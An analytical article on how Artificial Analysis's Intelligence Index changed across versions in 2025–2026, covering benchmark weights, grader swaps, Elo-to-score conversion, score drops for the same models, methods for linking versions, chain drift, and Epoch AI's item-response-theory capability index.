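The next table adds up the published weights. In it, "agentic" evaluations require the model to work through many steps with tools, and "private" evaluations have questions or answers that Artificial Analysis or its partners keep to themselves.

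| Weight | 4.1 (June) | 4.2 (September) | 4.3 (September) | 5.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, later knowledge work | 34% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Coding | 24% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Science | 24% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| General | 18% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Agentic evaluations | 50% | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Private evaluations | 18% | 40% | 45% | 60% |

In June, Artificial Analysis presented version 4.1 as a shift toward agentic work. By this count, the agentic share fell in September, because GDP.pdf and other single-answer tests gained weight, and then rose sharply in October. The rise includes the 10% weight of CritPt, which became agentic when models were given Python. The category labels don't show these changes, partly because version 5 moved GDP.pdf from the general category to knowledge work.

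### Changing the graders

Many evaluations ask for free-text answers, which a language model checks against a key. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three older grading models with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human judgment. The company called this update, version 4.1.1, minor. The new grader and an update to the τ³-Banking grader and tasks affected components with 44% of the index weight. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7, which means an average gain of about 6 points on the affected components.

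The company can't always avoid such changes. During version 4.0 it had to replace two grader models because Google was retiring them. A publisher that uses commercial models as graders cannot keep its grading constant for long, even if the questions don't change.

Version 5.0.1 is another regrade. CritPt made its grading more robust, and Artificial Analysis applied the new grading to all its results on the benchmark. Regrading every model avoids a break between old and new entries, but a score someone copied in October may no longer match the website.

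### How an Elo rating acquires a ceiling

AA-Briefcase is scored with Elo ratings, as in chess, rather than a percentage. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task, and Artificial Analysis combines the outcomes with simulated matches based on pass/fail checks to calculate the ratings. Only the difference between two ratings has meaning. On the usual scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their comparisons, and a model 400 points ahead should win ten for every loss. The ratings have no maximum, since a new model can always beat the current best.

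A weighted average needs a score between 0 and 1, so Artificial Analysis uses this conversion:

component score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

It then clamps the result to between 0 and 1, so a model rated 500 or lower gets no index points and a model rated 2500 or higher gets the full 15. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase at the launch of version 5 with a rating of 1812, which gives a component score of (1812 − 500) / 2000 = 0.656, or 9.8 of the 15 points.

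Between the two limits, every 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index. The component would abruptly stop rising at 2500, whereas a percentage score loses sensitivity gradually near its ceiling. A model at 2500 would win about 52 comparisons with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for every one it lost. Progress in the ratings could slow earlier, however, because the checks can't separate two models that both pass all of them, and judges may struggle to choose between two excellent reports.

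The company says it may change the limits as models improve, which would be another way to revise the index. If it raised the upper limit to 3500, the rating of 1812 would be worth 6.6 index points instead of 9.8.

Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. Otherwise, every new competitor could shift the fitted ratings of all the others, and old index scores would drift. The drawback is that the ratings of two models may be based on different groups of competitors.

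Only differences between ratings matter, so Artificial Analysis also has to fix one point on each scale. For AA-Briefcase, it sets GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort to 1000, which is worth 3.75 index points. For GDPval-AA, version 4.1 set human experts to 1000, but version 4.3.2 dropped that anchor and set DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 1600. The same update began to estimate how reliable the judges are when fitting the ratings for both evaluations. The ranking stayed largely the same, but the ratings shifted. On AA-Briefcase, a uniform shift of 100 points would change the index by 0.75 for every model between the limits, even if their work on the tasks had not changed.

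### How long each version lasted

The table lists all the versions in the company's history. The start date of version 4.3, 7 September, comes from Artificial Analysis' home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*.

| Version | In force | Lasted | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.3 | January 2024 to 10 February 2025 | 13 months | First four versions |
| 2.0 | 11 February to 4 August 2025 | 175 days | Not itemised |
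| 2.1 | 5 August 2025 | 1 day | IFBench and AIME 2025 in; MATH-500 and AIME 2024 out |
| 2.2 | 6 August to 1 September 2025 | 27 days | AA-LCR, a test of reading long documents, in |
| 3.0 | 2 September to December 2025 | 4 months | Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom in |
| 4.0 | January to 15 June 2026 | 5 months | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt in; MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 out |
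| 4.1 | 16 June to 5 August 2026 | 51 days | IFBench out; three components upgraded |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August to 3 September 2026 | 29 days | New graders |
| 4.2 | 4 to 6 September 2026 | 3 days | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in; GPQA Diamond out |
| 4.3 to 4.3.2 | 7 September to 26 October 2026 | 50 days | Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA in; then new judges and Elo scales |
| 5.0 | 27 October to November 2026 | under 5 weeks | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science in; three components upgraded and three removed |
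| 5.0.1 | since November 2026 | current | CritPt regraded |

Artificial Analysis published four versions of the index in 2025 and nine in the first eleven months of 2026. Releases did not speed up steadily, since three of the 2025 versions appeared within four weeks. The 2026 count also overstates the recent pace, because the company described versions 4.2 and 4.3 as parts of version 5 that it was releasing early. If we count them as one rollout, the set of benchmarks changed in January, in June and between early September and late October.

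IFBench stayed in the index for ten months and Terminal-Bench Hard for nine. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking, both added in June, lasted 83 days. FrontierCode 2.0 entered the index on the day Cognition released it, with the joint-highest weight.

Artificial Analysis wrote in its announcement of version 4.2 that it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" through major model launches. This policy makes the rankings easier to follow during a launch, but it keeps saturated benchmarks in the index for longer and concentrates the changes afterwards. The company published its results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, version 4.2 on 4 September, and version 4.3 on 7 September. A plot of the top score by date therefore includes a major new model and two new sets of benchmarks within five days.

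### Saturation, gaming and real work

Artificial Analysis gives three reasons for revising its index, often in the same sentence, but each implies something different about the old scores.

Of the reasons for removing a test, saturation is the easiest to check. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the top scores on two of the tests that Artificial Analysis dropped in January: 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, and 96.88% on the mathematics competition AIME 2025. Those scores may still have been accurate, but they left too little room to measure further improvement. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis.

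Gaming may have inflated the old scores. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions and answers can end up in the training data by accident. The DeepLearning.AI article suggests that such contamination may be one reason for the near-perfect scores. Artificial Analysis responded by raising the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% in version 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5.0. About a third of the first increase came from heavier weights for AA-Omniscience and CritPt, which were already private.

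It is hard to tell how much gaming there was. Scores on the new version of AA-Omniscience fell by 2 points on average, but the company had removed the questions it had published, removed saturated questions and added new ones, so nobody can attribute the drop to any one cause. The newsletter writer Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that people know much more about how to raise scores than about how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. If he is right, people will optimise for a good public test faster than anyone can replace it.

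Private tests make a bend harder to understand because outsiders can't check them for wrong answer keys, and so can't estimate the ceiling. Epoch AI could find the many errors in FrontierMath because it had access to the problems and solutions. Readers of the Intelligence Index have to trust that its private components contain far fewer errors.

Artificial Analysis also adds benchmarks to make the index reflect what people use AI for, as it did with GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA. Version 4.3, for example, replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA to cover broader business workflows. A benchmark replaced for this reason could still have plenty of headroom and no contamination. The choice depends on a judgment about which abilities matter, and the scores cannot show whether that judgment is correct.

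### What the number measures

Revisions also change what the index measures. In January the company described the Intelligence Index as text-only. Now models that accept images receive them in GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond. HLE-Diamond is a refined selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level academic questions. The index previously used only the exam's text questions, to keep models comparable. Of the 1,000 questions in the new set, 272 include images, and the company grades every model on all of them. A model that cannot process images gets only the text of those questions. If it failed all 272, it would lose up to 2.7 index points that an image-capable model with the same knowledge and reasoning could earn.

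The shift from answering questions to completing long tasks is larger. Evaluations in which models work with tools over many steps made up half of the weight in June and 70% by October. A developer that improved its model's factual knowledge in the meantime would gain less from version 5 than one that taught its model to recover from errors during a long programming task, though the reverse could have been true under September's weights.

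Version 5 kept AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0 from version 4.3, and together they make up 35% of the new index. It has none of the evaluations from version 4.1, which was only four months older, in the same form. Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index on the same day as version 5 to give readers a single scale across these changes.

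## What a version change does to the scores of the same models

When Artificial Analysis revises its index, it rescores the leading models under the new version. The models don't change, so any difference between a model's old and new scores comes from the revision alone.

### Sixteen models under six versions

The table below collects models that have scores under at least two versions. Most of the figures come from Artificial Analysis' own announcements, such as *Opus 5* (2026), *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) and Artificial Analysis (2026) on the launch of Claude Fable 5. The company no longer displays its old leaderboards, so some scores come from people who copied them at the time. Aigazine reported the last scores under version 3.0, and The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported the first under version 4.0. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces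 the leaderboard of 7 June 2026, nine days before version 4.1. Two of the August scores come from the blog of the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

| Model | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 61.4 | 56 | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | | 60.2 | 55 | | | |
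| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 57.2 | 46 | | | |
| MiniMax M3 | | 54.7 | 44 | | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | | 51.5 | 44 | | | |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | | 53.8 | 42 | | 26 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 64.9 | 60 | 62 | 50 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | | | 61 | 63 | 51 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 59 | 61 | 47 | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | | 51 | 52 | 38 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | | | | 53 | 36 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | | | 66 | 53 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | | | 53 | 57 |

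The copied scores are consistent with Artificial Analysis's own statements where the two overlap. For instance, the company put GPT-5.5 about five points behind Claude Fable 5, and the copied leaderboard puts it 4.7 points behind.

GPT-5.2 lost 23 points in January. Claude Fable 5 lost 15 points between June and September, despite gaining two in August when the company changed its graders. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost more than half its score over the same months, and its gap to Claude Fable 5 grew from 11 points under version 4.0 to 18 under version 4.1 and 24 under version 4.3.

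Revisions usually lower the scores of the best models less than those of the models somewhat below them. In June, the three leaders lost about 5 points each, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M3 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 11 or 12. The four-benchmark index shows why this can happen. Replacing its two easiest components lowers the score of a model at capability 130 or 140 by 46 points, but lowers the score of a model at 150 by only 34.5, because the stronger model already does well on the harder tests.

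A revision can also raise a score. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57 in October. The new Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a 15% weight, added about 1.5 points because the model scored 63% on it, above its previous average. Halving the weight of GDP.pdf, on which it scored 33%, added another point. FrontierCode 2.0, on which it scored 42%, lowered the total by about 1.7. The other 3 points or so came from the rebuilt components and from the removal of GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR.

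### Accounting for one drop

Claude Opus 5's index score fell from 63 to 51 between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3. The model had scored 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Artificial Analysis, but scored 49.0% on its replacement, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Each test had a weight of 10%, so the old one contributed 8.9 points and the new one 4.9. The 4.0-point difference accounts for a third of the drop.

A fuller account is possible for Claude Fable 5.1, which fell from 66 to 53, because the company published more of its component scores. The change in any weighted average splits into two sums:

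new index − old index = Σ w_new (s_new − s_old) + Σ (w_new − w_old)(s_old − I_old)

Here w is the weight of a component, s is the model's score on it and I_old is the model's index score before the revision. The first sum captures the effect of components becoming harder or easier, and the second captures the effect of changes in weight. Reducing a component's weight lowers the index if the model scored above its own average on that component. A component that enters or leaves the basket has only one known score, which is used for both s_old and s_new.

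| Change between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 | Effect on Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|
| GDP.pdf (26.2%) enters with a weight of 10% | −4.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (52.0%) replaces version 2.1 (91.4%) | −3.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (about 94%) leaves | −1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench goes from 16% to 10% | −1.5 |
| AA-Briefcase (1694 Elo, or about 60%) enters with 15% | −0.9 |
| Weight changes for HLE, SciCode and AA-Omniscience | −0.3 |
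| All other changes (the remainder) | −0.6 |
| Total | −13 |

The GPQA figure is an estimate based on Vals AI's list. The other inputs come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and Artificial Analysis' announcements of versions 4.2 and 4.3. The published totals are whole numbers, so the true drop could be between 12 and 14 points. The remainder also covers several large changes, including the removal of τ³-Banking, and these may have cancelled each other out.

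More than half of the drop, about 7 points, came from the two tests that the model had nearly mastered. It lost the GPQA points because the index no longer includes that test, and the Terminal-Bench points because that test became harder and counted for less. Most of the rest came from GDP.pdf, whose all-or-nothing scoring keeps even the best models' scores low.

### The open-weights gap

A revision that moves models by different amounts can change their order. On 17 August, Willison reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna. Three weeks later, under version 4.3, Luna was two points ahead. Artificial Analysis estimates the error of its index at about one point either way, so neither lead was large enough for a buyer to rely on.

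Larger shifts are harder to dismiss. According to Artificial Analysis, the best open-weights model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5.0. The best under version 5.0 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis counted as open although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best model whose weights were already available was 26 points behind.

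The 3-point gap very probably already reflected Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. The best open-weights model was at least 6 points behind when version 4.3 came out in early September, so a newer model must have closed most of the gap before the revision widened it again.

Four components explain almost all of the 12 points between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Component | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap |
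|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

These add up to at least 11 points. Version 5.0 introduced or rebuilt all four. The two models score nearly the same on the other half of the index, which consists of the four components kept from version 4.3 and a lightly revised AA-Omniscience.

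The gap may have widened because the old index's components were too easy to show the full difference between the models, and the harder tests in version 5.0 show more of it. Or the new components may test abilities in which Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker. If the first explanation is right, version 5.0 should widen all differences by a similar factor.

Effort settings, which control how long a model works on a task, give a rough measure of that factor. Artificial Analysis tests many models at several of these settings. From version 4.3 to version 5.0, the gap between the lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol, a factor of about 1.5 to 2. The same factor would have widened the open-weights gap from 3 points to between 4 and 6. That leaves at least 6 of the 12 points for the second explanation, so headroom accounts for at most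 about a third of the 9-point increase.

This estimate is crude, because a true gap of 3.4 points would also appear as 3, and extra effort probably helps most on long tasks that use tools, which gained a lot of weight in version 5.0. But the pattern of scores supports the same conclusion. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 67%, but scored only about half that on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. Both benchmarks consist of terminal tasks graded by automatic tests. If Terminal-Bench-Science were simply a harder version of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the leader on one should be near the top of the other.

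The scores are consistent with two explanations. Moonshot's model may be weaker at scientific work, or its developers may have tuned it for terminal tasks like those in the older public benchmark, in which case version 4.3 overstated its ability.

### What a reader sees after joining the scores

The next table lists the highest published score at several dates, under whichever version was in force.

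| Date | Version | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.2 | 69 |
| December 2025 | 3.0 | 73 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | 50 |
| 9 June 2026 | 4.0 | 64.9 |
| 16 June 2026 | 4.1 | 60 |
| 24 July 2026 | 4.1 | 61 |
| 6 August 2026 | 4.1.1 | 63 |
| 1 September 2026 | 4.1.1 | 66 |
| 7 September 2026 | 4.3 | 53 |
| 27 October 2026 | 5.0 | 58 |

Comparing the top score of August 2025 with the 61 of a year later, as datamager did, shows a decline of 8 points. Comparing December 2025 with October 2026 shows a decline of 15. Within version 4.0, however, the top score rose by 15 points in five months.

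A frontier line can't fall while the version stays the same, so any fall in a line that joins versions comes from a version change. A rise can come from a better model or a version change. The top score rose two points on 6 August, but Claude Opus 5 held first place before and after, so the new graders must have caused the gain.

datamager recovered old leaderboards from the Internet Archive and found that one revision had changed the published scores by 30% on average and by up to 50% for the worst-hit model. The blog post does not name the revision, but January's fits, since the three leading models in the table above lost between 30% and 34% of their scores.

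### Three ways to link two versions

The most direct way to avoid a break is to run the old models on the new tests, but this is expensive. A single run of version 4.0 cost $2,322 for GPT-5.2 at its highest setting, according to The Decoder, and Artificial Analysis repeats many of its tests to reduce noise. Developers also withdraw old models, after which nobody can test them. Even if every old model could be rerun, the early ones would all score close to zero on today's tests, so the start of the line would be nearly flat.

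The alternative is linking, which uses models scored under both versions to convert scores from one version to the other. The June 2026 revision is a good test case because seven models in the first table have scores under both version 4.0 and version 4.1.

Linking by a constant assumes that the revision moved every model's score by the same amount. The seven models lost 8.1 points on average, so we would add 8.1 to every version 4.1 score. Claude Fable 5 would then get 68.1 instead of its actual version 4.0 score of 64.9, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro would get 50.1 instead of 53.8. A constant link gets the average right but overrates the strongest models and underrates some of the others, because the revision also changed the gaps between models.

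Linking by a straight line allows for this by stretching the scale as well as shifting it. One common choice is the line that gives the shared models the same average and the same spread under both versions. For the June revision it is

old score = 57.7 + 0.66 × (new score − 49.6)

This line reproduces six of the seven old scores to within 2 points, and the seventh to within 2.5. It fits well only in the range of the shared models, from 42 to 60. For example, it would convert a score of zero under version 4.1 to 25, which makes little sense.

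Linking by matching ranks makes no assumption about the shape of the conversion. The best shared model on the new version gets the best old score, the second-best gets the second-best old score, and scores in between are interpolated. The method needs many shared models, since seven ranks give a very coarse conversion. It also can't convert scores higher than any in the shared set, which include every new point on a frontier line. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 under version 4.1, a point above the best shared model, so we know only that its converted score should be at least 64.9.

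We can check the constant link against the September revision. Four frontier models lost an average of 12.75 points between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3. Adding that to GPT-6 Astra's 53 on version 4.3 gives about 66 on the older scale. But users who had seen the older leaderboard recalled that GPT-6 Astra was level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 61. If they were right, the link overestimated GPT-6 Astra's older score by about 5 points, even though the revision was only days old and the shared models were among the strongest available.

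### Why the conversion rate depends on the shared models

Real revisions change skills, graders and tools at the same time, so it is hard to tell why a link fails. In the four-benchmark example, a single capability determines every score, without noise. The old basket has components at difficulties 110, 120, 130 and 140, and the new one has them at 130, 140, 150 and 160.

| Capability | Old basket | New basket | New points per old point since the previous row |
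|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 38 | 3.5 | |
| 130 | 62 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 140 | 84 | 38 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 96.5 | 62 | 1.9 |

The number of new-basket points that correspond to one old-basket point nearly quadruples over this range. The old basket is most sensitive at capability 120 to 130, where the new one barely responds, and it nears its ceiling at 140 to 150, where the new one is most sensitive.

Suppose a publisher wants to convert a score of 62 on the new basket to the old basket's scale, and the score belongs to a model at capability 150. If the shared models are at 120 and 130, a straight line through them gives an old score of 151. If they are at 130 and 140, it gives 108. If they are at 140 and 150, it gives 96.5, which is correct. The first two results exceed the old basket's maximum of 100 because the line extends beyond the shared models. A publisher who links versions for a trend chart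 has to extend the line this way every time a stronger model appears.

The same problem shows up in the real scores. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were 4.7 points apart on the old version and 5 on the new one, a rate of about 1.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were 3 points apart on the old version and 9 on the new one, a rate of 3. The rate for January can't be estimated from the top three models. The two that had scored 73 got 50 and 48, an average of 49, and the one that had scored 70 also got 49, so a line fitted to these points would be flat.

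More shared models would help, but publishers rarely have them on the day of a revision. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka keeps an online gallery of language-model designs that includes their index scores. According to Raschka (2026), 87 of the gallery's models had a page at Artificial Analysis on 2 November 2026, but only 15 of those had a version 5.0 score. Raschka stores the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and doesn't convert between them.

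### Errors that build up in a chain

Linking several versions in a row creates a further problem, known in price statistics as chain drift. A consumer price index also has to change its basket, because people stop buying some goods and start buying others. Statisticians often compare each period only with the one before and multiply the changes together. The result can differ from a direct comparison of the first and last periods.

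In a simple example, coffee and tea both start at a price of 1. Coffee rises to 2 and then returns to 1, while tea stays at 1. An index that averages the price ratios rises by a factor of 1.5 in the first period, the average of 2 and 1. In the second period the ratios are 0.5 and 1, so the index changes by a factor of 0.75. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.125, so the index ends 12.5% higher even though both prices are back where they started. After six such cycles it would have doubled. Using the geometric mean of the ratios removes the drift in this example, and statisticians choose their formulas partly for this reason.

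Capability indices can drift in the same way. Suppose the publisher of the four-benchmark index switches to the new basket when the best model is at capability 140. To hide the drop from 84 to 38, it adds 46 to all later scores. When capability reaches 150, the new basket gives 62, so the index is 108. If the publisher then returns to the old basket and again adds a constant to avoid a jump, the index stays at 108. That is 11.5 points higher than the 96.5 the same model would have scored if the publisher had kept the old basket throughout.

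No publisher would return to a saturated basket, but the example shows that a chained score depends on when the publisher switched and which models it used. In a real case, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 under version 4.1.1, which corresponds to 64 under version 4.1 because the new graders raised the leading models' scores by 2 points. Linking to version 4.0 through the three strongest shared models adds 5.2 points and gives 69. The January revision lowered the scores of its three shared models by 23 points on average, so the score on the version 3.0 scale is 92. The result is 95 if we use all seven shared models for the June link, and 90 if we use the straight line.

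The published top score fell from 73 to 53 between December and September, but by all three figures the chained score rose from 73 to at least 90. The rise is surely real, but its size is doubtful. Version 3.0 had ten components, including Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 59.1% and 62.0%. If all ten had equal weights, the model would have needed perfect scores on the other eight to reach 92. The chained score is therefore almost certainly higher than the model could have earned on version 3.0.

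The error comes mainly from the January link, which converts a score of 69 using models that scored about 50 under version 4.0. This assumes that version 3.0 scores would have kept rising point for point with version 4.0 scores even as version 3.0's components saturated. A careful publisher would add a warning to such a chart, and probably an error band that widens with every link.

### Resetting or keeping the line continuous

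Given these difficulties, Artificial Analysis has a reasonable case for resetting the Intelligence Index without trying to link its versions. Its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, explained their reasoning in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview. Hill-Smith said that the first version "would be completely saturated right now" because even quite small models can solve most of what it tested. He also thinks that once developers start to target what an index measures, the only remedy is new tests.

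The index also serves people who are choosing a model today. Cameron and Hill-Smith started the site because Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and could find no independent comparison of models. The company now sells reports to businesses that face similar choices. VentureBeat points out that a saturated test is of little use to these customers. In July, according to Artificial Analysis, the top three models on version 4.1 were within three points of each other, which is not much more than the margin of error.

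Harder tests widen the score gap between a model's effort settings. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest settings was 10 points under version 4.3 and 20 under version 5.0. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which costs about ten times as much per task. A customer deciding whether to pay for the higher setting gets a clearer answer from the newer version and doesn't need a comparison with GPT-5.2.

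The people arguing for continuity want to follow progress over time. datamager, who built a private index for this purpose, accepts that the resets are deliberate but argues that the same data could support a continuous scale. Globaia, whose website charts global trends, used the Intelligence Index to show the competition between AI developers since 2023. It switched to Epoch AI's index in November 2026 because version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index covered only the newest models.

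The timing of a version change can also raise doubts. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 the day after it published its results for GPT-6 Astra, and some users suspected that it had rushed the update because the model's earlier score looked too low. GPT-6 Astra scored 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol under version 4.2. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a 6-point lead under version 4.3.

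The company says it brought forward changes it had already planned for version 5. The extra 2 points in version 4.3 also have an ordinary explanation, the switch to Terminal-Bench 4.0. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 19.2 percentage points on that test, which is worth 1.9 index points. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored close to 90% on the previous version of Terminal-Bench, which left little room for any model to pull ahead. A publisher could avoid such suspicions by announcing a fixed schedule of revisions in advance, but it would then sometimes have to keep a saturated test for longer.

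Some of the critics' demands would be easy to meet. A publisher could keep every old leaderboard online, print the version number next to each score, and run the leading models under both versions for a few weeks after each revision. Readers could then link the two versions' scores themselves and see how much the results depend on which models they use.

In January, Hill-Smith told Latent Space that almost every talk he or Cameron gave began with a chart of the Intelligence Index over time. Artificial Analysis now uses a separate index, the Progress Index, for such charts.

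## How Epoch AI places models and benchmarks on one scale

Each time Epoch AI updates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it uses all the scores it has collected to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty in a single calculation. The method, called item response theory, comes from school testing. It avoids linking index versions one after another, which goes wrong because each link depends on the few models that have scores on both sides of it.

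### From exam questions to whole benchmarks

Item response theory gives each exam question, or item, its own curve, which shows how likely a pupil of a given ability is to answer it correctly. In the common two-parameter version, the curve depends on the question's difficulty and its discrimination, which correspond to a benchmark's difficulty and steepness. Statisticians estimate the abilities and the curves together from the pupils' answers.

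We learn more about a pupil's ability from some answers than from others. If a strong pupil gets an easy question right, we learn almost nothing about exactly how strong the pupil is. Computerised exams therefore give harder questions to pupils who are doing well.

The ECI grew out of a 2025 paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They applied the theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, using percentage scores in place of right or wrong answers. They did this to cover far more benchmarks, since many testers publish only average scores.

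Ho and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this choice. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both makes it count about twice as much, even though the questions are the same. A fit to individual questions would not have this flaw.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a steepness of 0.2, and one model scores 88% on the old benchmark and 50% on the new one. On the logistic curve, 88% puts the model 10 units above the old benchmark's difficulty, and 50% puts it level with the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore 10 units harder.

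An earlier model took only the old benchmark and scored 50%, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A later model took only the new benchmark, which is 10 units harder, and scored 88%. That score puts it 10 units above the new benchmark and 20 units above the earlier model. We can therefore measure the gap between the two models even though they took no test in common.

Epoch AI also has to estimate each benchmark's steepness, which takes at least two models of different capability, and real scores scatter around the benchmarks' curves. The overlap between benchmarks can be small. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports scores on the mathematics tests GSM8K, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which is a set of competition problems. Models of GPT-5's generation connect the last two tests well. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath at medium effort, and o4-mini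 scored 82% and 17% at high effort.

Only five models in the data have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five got at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. These scores show that OTIS Mock AIME is much harder, but they are too close to the ends of both curves to give a good estimate of how much harder. That estimate has to come mostly from benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, which is one reason to keep many benchmarks in the fit, including old ones.

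### Which scores go in

Epoch AI runs 13 of its 59 benchmarks itself and takes results for another 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as GSM8K, it relies on scores that developers reported. Developers may publish only their best results, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that this could bias the index if the index relied on such reports alone. Epoch AI still runs GPQA Diamond itself, although Artificial Analysis has dropped it.

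Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that report Elo ratings because all scores have to lie between 0 and 1. It then corrects for guessing, so that chance performance counts as zero. On a four-option test, a score of 25% becomes 0, 40% becomes 20%, and GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond becomes 95.1%. If a model has taken both the old and the corrected version of a FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI uses only the corrected result in the fit, so that nearly identical questions don't count twice.

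When a model has several results on a benchmark, from different effort settings or providers, Epoch AI uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Because results are noisy, the highest tends to slightly overstate the model's ability. A model's scores on different benchmarks may also come from different settings.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model enters the index only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Epoch AI previously required four scores of any value. A model with four scores of 99% would have met the old requirement, though such scores barely show how capable it is. Once a model qualifies, the index uses all its scores, including those near 0 and 1.

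### From scores to capabilities

The expected score of model m on benchmark b follows the same logistic curve as in the four-benchmark example:

μ = σ(α_b(θ_m − D_b))

In that example the capability θ_m, the difficulty D_b and the steepness α_b were given, but Epoch AI has to estimate all three from the scores.

Actual scores scatter around the expected ones. Epoch AI models the scatter with a beta distribution, a flexible curve that covers only the range between 0 and 1. If n_b is the standard deviation of scores on benchmark b when the expected score is 50%, then

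score ~ Beta(μk, (1 − μ)k), with k = 1/(4n_b²) − 1

The standard deviation at any other expected score μ is 2n_b√(μ(1 − μ)), so the scatter shrinks toward both ends. Epoch AI centres its starting assumption on n_b = 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 at 90% and 2.8 at 98%. Each benchmark has its own n_b, so noisy benchmarks get less weight.

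A beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, and a perfect score on the logistic curve would require infinite capability. Epoch AI therefore clips all scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. These limits are a matter of judgment, and Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the treatment of perfect scores affects the results.

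The estimation is Bayesian: Epoch AI starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and uses the scores to narrow it. All capabilities and difficulties within a wide range start out equally plausible. For steepness and noise, the fit also estimates how much benchmarks typically vary, so a benchmark with few scores ends up closer to the typical values. The software then draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses, drawing more plausible combinations more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across these draws, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

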